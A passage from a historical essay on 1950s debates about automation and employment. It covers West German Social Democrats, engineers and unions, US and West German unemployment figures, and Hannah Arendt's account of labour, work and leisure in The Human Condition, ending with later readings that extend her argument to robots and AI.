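Schmid quoted Pollock's new book on the definition of automation and on the factory of the future, where an employee sits in the control room reading a newspaper because he is needed only in exceptional cases. Schwarz checked both quotations against the book and found that Schmid had altered them slightly. Schmid also cited Pollock in support of planning and, like him, warned against leaving firms to automate simply to save wages. This audience already knew of Pollock, since a society of Social Democratic academics had organised the series that included his Munich lecture.

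The party adopted only part of Pollock's argument. It wanted an active state within a market economy, whereas he suggested that automation might require a different economic order. But Schmid shared Pollock's fear of a technical elite, and even spoke of an affinity between how engineers and totalitarian rulers think. To counter this danger, he proposed educating far more people, in politics and the arts as well as technology. His proposal partly answered a question Pollock had left open, which was how voters could check the experts who did the planning.

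Some American examples became more impressive when they were retold in Munich. Schmid told the delegates that Ford's Cleveland plant needed a fifth of the workers the old method had required. Reuther's figures, 41 workers instead of 117, come to more than a third. The Fourth International, the journal that published Chester, quoted both the American car workers' union's claim that one man would do the work of five and a Ford spokesman's estimate of a 25 to 30 per cent saving in direct labour. Schmid also praised American unions for securing a guaranteed annual income, although Reuther had settled for 26 weeks of partial pay a year earlier.

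### The engineers and Schelsky

Siegfried Balke, an engineer who became minister for atomic affairs, dismissed the Social Democrats' proposals as "social policy in advance" and "pure demagoguery". He wrote in 1957 that mechanisation and automation were as old as technology. Contributors to the journal of the Association of German Engineers (VDI) argued similarly. Herwart Opitz, a specialist in machine tools, saw no sign of a revolution because automation had developed continuously. Carl Martin Dolezalek, a professor of manufacturing in Stuttgart, called automation a logical continuation of efforts to rationalise production that were as old as humanity.

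The engineers had a point when they denied that automation was a technical revolution. Automatic control had a long history, as Diebold and Wiener both acknowledged, and firms usually introduced it one process at a time. But slow technical development can still have drastic social effects. An anniversary article in the VDI journal rejected the phrase "technical revolution" but predicted a social change that might far exceed the one industrialisation had caused in the nineteenth century. Schwarz thinks the engineers also wanted to avoid any suspicion of political radicalism.

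On jobs, the engineers contradicted Pollock. They expected workers to move into services, following the French economist Jean Fourastié, who held that productivity rises faster in industry than in services. In a country running short of labour, they saw higher productivity as a way to make up for the shortage. Dolezalek added that an idle automatic line wastes so much capital that owners would have a strong interest in steady production. That gives owners a reason to want an economy without slumps, but no individual owner can bring one about. Dolezalek did not leave everything to the market, however, and warned that the pursuit of profit could destroy the leisure automation made possible.

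Helmut Schelsky, a sociologist in Hamburg, published *Die sozialen Folgen der Automatisierung* ("The Social Consequences of Automation") in 1957. Like the engineers, he was reluctant to call developments in his own society a revolution. He also asked why people expected so much from automation. In a passage quoted by Schwarz (2015) in *Werkzeuge der Geschichte*, he argued that the utopias of earlier centuries had worn out, and that the mere existence of new technical possibilities was becoming a "universal substitute for utopia".

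Schelsky's remark fits the Social Democrats rather well, since they were giving up the expectation of a workers' revolution while promising great things from a technological one. It also fits engineers who expected automation to abolish drudgery. The remark helps explain why automation aroused such strong hopes. But people may have poor reasons for believing a forecast that turns out to be correct, so the remark has no bearing on Pollock's reasoning about employment.

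### What the unions wanted

West German unions had taken a position on rationalisation before the word "automation" was common. In 1950 the research institute of their federation, the DGB, drafted a statement asking for a share of the gains and support for affected workers. In 1955 the DGB called for a five-day, 40-hour week. The following year the metalworkers' union, IG Metall, and the employers agreed to cut the week from 48 hours to 45 without loss of pay. To maintain output after this cut, a firm needs about 6.7 per cent more workers or an equal rise in output per hour (48 ÷ 45 = 1.067). Because productivity was growing quickly, employers could shorten the week without hiring many more people.

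German unions also had a stronger legal basis for influencing decisions. A 1951 law gave employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of large coal and steel companies, and a 1952 law gave works councils weaker rights elsewhere. The unions made their most detailed demands on retraining later. The white-collar union DAG took up automation at its 1957 congress, and in 1965 published a ten-point programme that included educational leave, severance pay and protection for workers whose employer moved them to other jobs.

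Schwarz traces the West German unions' approach to Reuther and the American unions, and documents no comparable influence from Pollock. IG Metall published a collection of material on automation in 1957, but its large conferences, with American speakers, began only in 1963. Pollock and the unions both wanted public action to maintain employment. But the unions had asked for help for displaced workers six years before his book appeared, so he was hardly the source of their programme.

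*Die Ersetzung des Menschen?* (Hessler 2015), a study of how West Germans discussed people and machines, summarises the historian Johannes Platz's argument that the unions' attitude changed from sceptical to participating, and that their discussions made the public debate more sober. The first claim holds up as a description of what the unions did. By the 1960s they were bringing together scientists, officials and employers, and demanding specific rights in the workplace. It is less convincing as an account of what they believed, because the 1950 statement already accepted rationalisation with conditions. The tone also did not always become more sober. Hessler quotes a contributor to the 1963 conference who called on lawyers, doctors, sociologists and everyone else to secure a place where people could remain human in an almost perfect technical world.

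American unions accepted automation on similar terms. George Meany, who led the newly merged AFL-CIO, said that labour would not resist industrial progress, according to a press report of March 1956, *Another Industrial Revolution Predicted By American Labour*. He wanted unions to expand retraining and supported supplementary benefits in case re-equipping factories caused widespread unemployment.

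The unions differed more in what they bargained for. American workers already had a 40-hour week but meagre public benefits, so Reuther concentrated on income during layoffs. German workers had a longer week and were in growing demand, so their unions pushed harder for shorter hours. Unions in both countries left overall employment to the state. The CIO's programme had little effect on Congress, which passed no major law on structural unemployment until the Area Redevelopment Act of 1961, as Commentary recounts. The West German Social Democrats wanted public planning to guarantee an annual wage, which Reuther had sought from companies. They remained in opposition, and the economic boom raised employment more than their programme could.

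### The employment record

Official statistics show unemployment moving in opposite directions in the two countries after 1957. The United States measured it with a household survey and West Germany with labour-office registers, so the trends are more comparable than the levels.

| Year | US unemployment | US manufacturing jobs | West German unemployment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1955 | 4.4% | 16.9 million | 5.6% |
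| 1956 | 4.1% | 17.2 million | 4.4% |
| 1957 | 4.3% | 17.2 million | 3.7% |
| 1958 | 6.8% | 15.9 million | 3.7% |
| 1959 | 5.5% | 16.7 million | 2.6% |
| 1960 | 5.5% | 16.8 million | 1.3% |

West German industry employed a little under 7 million people in 1955 and about 8 million in 1960, although the return of the Saarland in 1957 accounts for some of the increase.

These figures are evidence against the prediction of mass unemployment within the decade. They also weaken the American optimists' case, since unemployment did not return to its 1956 level after the recession of 1958. But a recession followed by weak demand could produce the same pattern without any new machines. West Germany shows that industry could modernise and hire at the same time while exports and domestic demand were growing fast. The country had too few automatic factories to test Pollock's forecast of what would happen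 once they were common.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that technology removed more than a million manufacturing jobs looks like a more direct test. The growth in total employment that critics cited in response does not contradict this estimate, because the total covers far more industries and mostly different years. Factories could lose a million jobs while schools, hospitals and government offices gained several million.

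"Removed by technology" is also hard to define. Suppose output per worker in an industry rises by 17 per cent and output by 10 per cent. Employment then falls by about 6 per cent (1.10 ÷ 1.17 = 0.94). From the same figures, one economist can blame machines for raising productivity and another can blame weak demand for not keeping up. They disagree about how fast demand could have grown, which a count of jobs doesn't measure.

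Commentary's argument depends on the same assumption. Commentary calculated that, with productivity rising by 3.6 per cent a year and 60 million people in the private labour force, the economy had to create about 2.1 million jobs a year just to keep unemployment from rising, before counting new entrants. That many jobs would disappear if output stood still. In a growing economy, many of those workers keep their jobs because their employers use the higher productivity to produce more.

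Commentary objected more convincingly that displaced factory workers often lacked the skills for the new government jobs. National totals also don't show where jobs are lost. Patman's subcommittee had heard in 1955 that automation in Detroit meant unemployment in South Bend, Indiana, where the car maker Studebaker was based. In December 1963 Studebaker closed its operations there with a week's notice, putting 7,000 people out of work, more than 7 per cent of the city's work force.

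## Arendt on a society of labourers without labour, 1958

Hannah Arendt (1906–1975), a political philosopher who had fled Nazi Germany and settled in the United States, asked in *The Human Condition* (1958) what people would do with their lives if machines took over most of their labour. Unions and employers disagreed about whether displaced workers would find other jobs, but both assumed that people needed jobs, which Arendt did not take for granted.

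The book grew out of an unfinished project on Marx and then out of lectures she gave in Chicago in April 1956, the year of Pollock's study. Only a few passages deal with automation, and they depend on a distinction between three kinds of activity.

### Labour, work and action

In section 1, Arendt defines labour as activity that meets the body's recurring needs, and work as activity that makes lasting things. She defines action as what people do directly with one another when they begin something whose outcome nobody can predict.

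In section 12, Arendt uses bread as an example of labour and a table as an example of work. Baking bread is labour because people eat the loaf within a day or so and somebody has to bake another. Making a table is work because the table may outlive the carpenter. A good example of action is the citizens' councils that Hungarians formed during the 1956 uprising, which Arendt followed with enthusiasm, according to Margaret Canovan's introduction to the 1998 edition.

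Labour also includes cleaning and upkeep (section 13). Arendt counts ploughing as labour too, because land stays cultivated only if somebody keeps tilling it, even though ploughing resembles work in turning wilderness into farmland (section 18).

By this definition a factory hand is a labourer even if the factory makes tables, because he endlessly repeats one small operation and customers soon replace what he helps to make (section 16). Arendt therefore dismissed the hope, held by Diebold and other writers, that repair jobs in automatic factories would give people a craftsman's satisfaction. In a note to section 20, she replied that the craftsman had disappeared from the factory "long before anybody knew about automation".

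Another note cites a German investigation in which about 90 per cent of workers preferred monotonous tasks, apparently because they could think about something else. If so, partial automation could take away the one advantage of a dull job. Stanley Tylak could not let his mind wander while he watched his lights and switches at Ford.

### Emptied factories

The prologue begins with the launch of the first artificial satellite in 1957 and then turns to automation, which Arendt expected to empty the factories, probably within "a few decades". People had always wanted to escape from labour, and a privileged few had managed it. Arendt thought automation would soon free everyone, but in a society that had forgotten what the freedom was for. In her view, modern people treated every occupation as a way of making a living, and even presidents and prime ministers thought of their offices as jobs. She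 could imagine nothing worse than the prospect of "a society of laborers without labor".

Arendt compared this to a fairy tale in which granting a wish defeats its purpose, because people get what they meant to ask for but have no use for it. Wiener made a similar comparison two years later, when he retold "The Monkey's Paw", but he worried that a machine would grant a wish too literally.

Arendt offered no remedy. She wrote that solutions were a matter for practical politics and the agreement of many people, and that no single theorist could supply them. She gave little evidence for her claim that society no longer knew any activity higher than labour. The Hungarian councils count against it, since factory workers formed many of them without first enjoying years of leisure. In section 45 she makes a more defensible and less alarming claim, conceding that modern people can still make things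 and act, although she thinks the experience has become rare.

### Free time and consumption

Marx hoped that free time would allow everyone to develop higher abilities. Arendt thought his model was the Athens of Pericles, with productive machinery replacing slaves. In section 17 she objected that he treated human energy like physical energy, as if whatever people did not use up in drudgery would automatically go to something better. In her view, a labourer's spare time "is never spent in anything but consumption", and more of it only increases his appetites. If automation removed nearly all labour, she thought, people would use their strength to consume.

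She also thought people overrated the progress in shortening working hours because they compared the present with the worst years of early industry. She cites one estimate that the Middle Ages had 141 official holidays a year, and another that the English working day was ten hours in the seventeenth century.

Arendt's worry about consumption bears directly on the compensation argument. A hypothetical town has 1,000 households, each with four chairs that last 40 years, so it needs 4,000 ÷ 40 = 100 new chairs a year. If the local factory doubles output per worker, it has to sell 200 a year to keep all its workers. Once the households have all the chairs they want, it can keep selling that many in the town only if people replace them after 20 years instead of 40.

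The industrial witnesses at the 1955 hearings, who expected new products to keep everybody busy, would have called this a success. Arendt called it a "waste economy", one that must discard things almost as fast as it makes them or break down. She was right that full employment can depend on waste, but it does not have to. The townspeople could spend their savings on teachers or nurses, and much of the growth in American employment after 1957 came from public services.

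The word "never" is harder to defend. Many of the Akron rubber workers used their short shifts to take a second job, which is labour rather than consumption, although the wages may have paid for some consumption. Arendt would have needed to say what the others did with their time. Her own account of Athens also suggests that people's use of free time depends on their institutions. Citizens spent their days on politics partly because the city required it, and a note to section 2 mentions that those who refused to take sides in factional strife could lose their citizenship.

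Pili (2025), in *Agli albori dell'IA. Automazione e condizione umana in Hannah Arendt*, recounts that Arendt returned to free time in a 1964 lecture, "On the Human Condition", where she distinguished leisure (the Latin *otium*) from vacant time. She had already drawn half of this distinction in the 1958 book. In a note to section 17, she describes ancient leisure as deliberate abstention from everything connected with merely staying alive, including consumption, and points out that the Greeks lived frugally. A machine cannot provide leisure in this sense. If it cuts a job from 40 hours a week to 20, the worker gains 20 vacant hours, which he may spend shopping, worrying about money or serving on the town council.

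### From the steam engine to automation

In section 20, Arendt divides modern technology into stages. The steam engine still imitated nature, using natural forces much as water mills and windmills had. Early machine tools imitated the movements of the hand. With electricity, people began to set off processes that would never have occurred without human action. Manufacturing changed from a series of separate steps into a continuous process, first on the assembly line and then in the automatic factory.

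Most of what Arendt says about factories here comes from Diebold. She quotes his warning against reproducing the operator's hand movements and draws on his advice about redesigning products. From this she concludes that the machine's capacity will replace human standards of use and beauty in determining the shape of the things people live with.

This reads too much into Diebold's advice. Carpenters have always chosen joints that their tools can cut, and a radio with sprayed metal wiring still has to satisfy the person who buys it. A product designed for automatic production may also last longer than the one it replaces, depending on the materials and on what the manufacturer wants to sell.

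Arendt also wrote that automation makes the distinction between operation and product obsolete, as in nature, where a tree exists only by growing. The comparison suits an oil refinery better than Ford's Cleveland plant, where finished engine blocks came off the line one by one. She called a process automatic if it moves by itself and is therefore beyond deliberate interference. Feedback systems do not fit this description. A thermostat runs by itself, but somebody sets the temperature and can change it.

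Arendt's most original contribution, in the same section, was to ask "whether machines still serve the world and its things". She thought the debate had gone astray by asking instead whether people were the masters or the slaves of their machines. By "world" she meant the lasting things, such as houses, furniture and works of art, that people share and that give their lives some stability.

The answer to this question does not depend on how workers fare. It might be no even if wages were high, hours were short and every machine worked as intended. Wiener's imaginary bottle factory went wrong because it made bottles nobody would buy. By Arendt's standard, the factory might also go wrong if customers bought every bottle and threw it away the same afternoon.

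The notes to these pages clearly show Diebold's influence, and they also cite the sociologists Georges Friedmann and Daniel Bell. The notes on automation mention neither Wiener nor Pollock, and the index to the 1998 edition has no entry for either. Friedmann wrote the preface to the French edition of Pollock's book, but Arendt cites only his works from 1946 and 1953, before Pollock had published on automation. She may still have read Pollock or Wiener, but *The Human Condition* gives no reason to say that either influenced her.

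Automation was only one of Arendt's concerns about technology. *The Archimedean point* (2014), a study of her writing on science, places it in the context of post-war fears of nuclear weapons and uncontrollable technical development. In section 20 of *The Human Condition*, she moves directly from the automatic factory to the atomic bomb.

### What computing machines show about reason

Section 23 distinguishes three mental activities that people often confuse. Thought has no purpose outside itself and no result that anyone can test it by. Cognition pursues a definite aim, as in science, and fails if it produces nothing. Logical reasoning draws conclusions from premises, and its rules compel a healthy mind to accept, for example, that two and two make four.

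Arendt compared logical reasoning to physical strength. Intelligence tests measure it, as other devices measure the strength of an arm, and machines can surpass both. Computers broke multiplication down into repeated addition and outperformed people through speed, just as the division of labour broke a craft down into simple motions. She argued that computers proved only that Thomas Hobbes had been wrong to regard "reckoning with consequences" as the highest human capacity.

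Wiener and Pollock had also expected machines to take over mental tasks, but they were concerned with what would happen to the people paid to do them. Arendt drew a conclusion about the mental skills themselves, which does not help a bookkeeper whose work is automated. Her description of computers also dated quickly. By 1960 Wiener could point to a checkers program that had learned to beat its programmer. No machine could be evidence against her if she replied that the program was still only calculating and counted everything a machine does as calculation. Her case for thought is stronger where it does not rely on what machines cannot do, because people may have reason to think for themselves even when a machine can reach the same answer faster.

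### Income and ownership

Arendt assumed that automation would largely abolish labour within a few decades. The employment figures of the 1950s neither confirmed nor refuted this, but those decades have passed and many millions of people still work in factories. Her own definition of labour also makes its abolition less likely, because it includes cooking, cleaning and nursing, which would remain even if the factories emptied. She was more cautious in section 17, where she admitted that the fall in working hours had still left people far from a life without labour, and that a true consumers' society was more alarming as an ideal than as an existing fact.

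Arendt also wrote very little about who would own the machines or who would lose their wages. A laid-off car worker of 50 has to worry about the rent before asking what a free life is for. According to *De-Centering Arendt* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, she was among the intellectuals who warned that automation would affect some parts of the population more than others, and that a society built on wage labour could not simply abandon it. But she hardly discusses these unequal effects in *The Human Condition*.

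Even if Reuther had won every displaced worker a full wage for life, instead of 26 weeks of partial pay, he would have solved only the problem of income. Arendt's question about how people would spend their time would remain, so to that extent her argument holds despite the objection.

Ownership is harder to set aside, because it also affects her question about the world. In the town with the chairs, whoever controls the factory decides whether the chairs are built to last 20 years or 40. If a few owners or, as Pollock feared, a technical elite make that decision, other people have little say in whether machines serve a lasting world.

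### Later readings

In *The robot condition*, Dinan (2017) reads Arendt alongside Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot". In Dinan's view, both writers suspected that using technology to overcome labour would undermine people's capacity to begin something new, and both doubted that "practical" means could solve the problem. The second point fits Arendt only if "practical" is read as "technical", because her prologue leaves the answers to practical politics.

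Care for old people also tests Arendt's categories. In the Hannah Arendt Center's *Machine-man and man-machines in the last stage of the laboring society* (2013), Gregor Fitzi observed that developers hoped robots would make up for the lack of young carers, while nobody considered organising society differently. Washing and feeding someone is labour by Arendt's definition, but it also happens directly between people, which she regarded as the mark of action. A machine that takes over the task may therefore remove contact between people as well as toil.

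Pili applies Arendt's argument to artificial intelligence, and reads her as a critic of what automation does to a society devoted to consumption, not of automation itself. The danger is that machines free people from labour but leave them with empty time and a new dependence on consuming. Pili therefore wants to rethink political, educational and economic institutions so that they support meaningful action. Including economic institutions helps repair the main omission in Arendt's account. AI also raises a difficulty Arendt did not foresee. In section 16 she wrote that mass production still needed workmanship only for designing and making the original models, so if AI takes over design too, it will replace work as well as labour.
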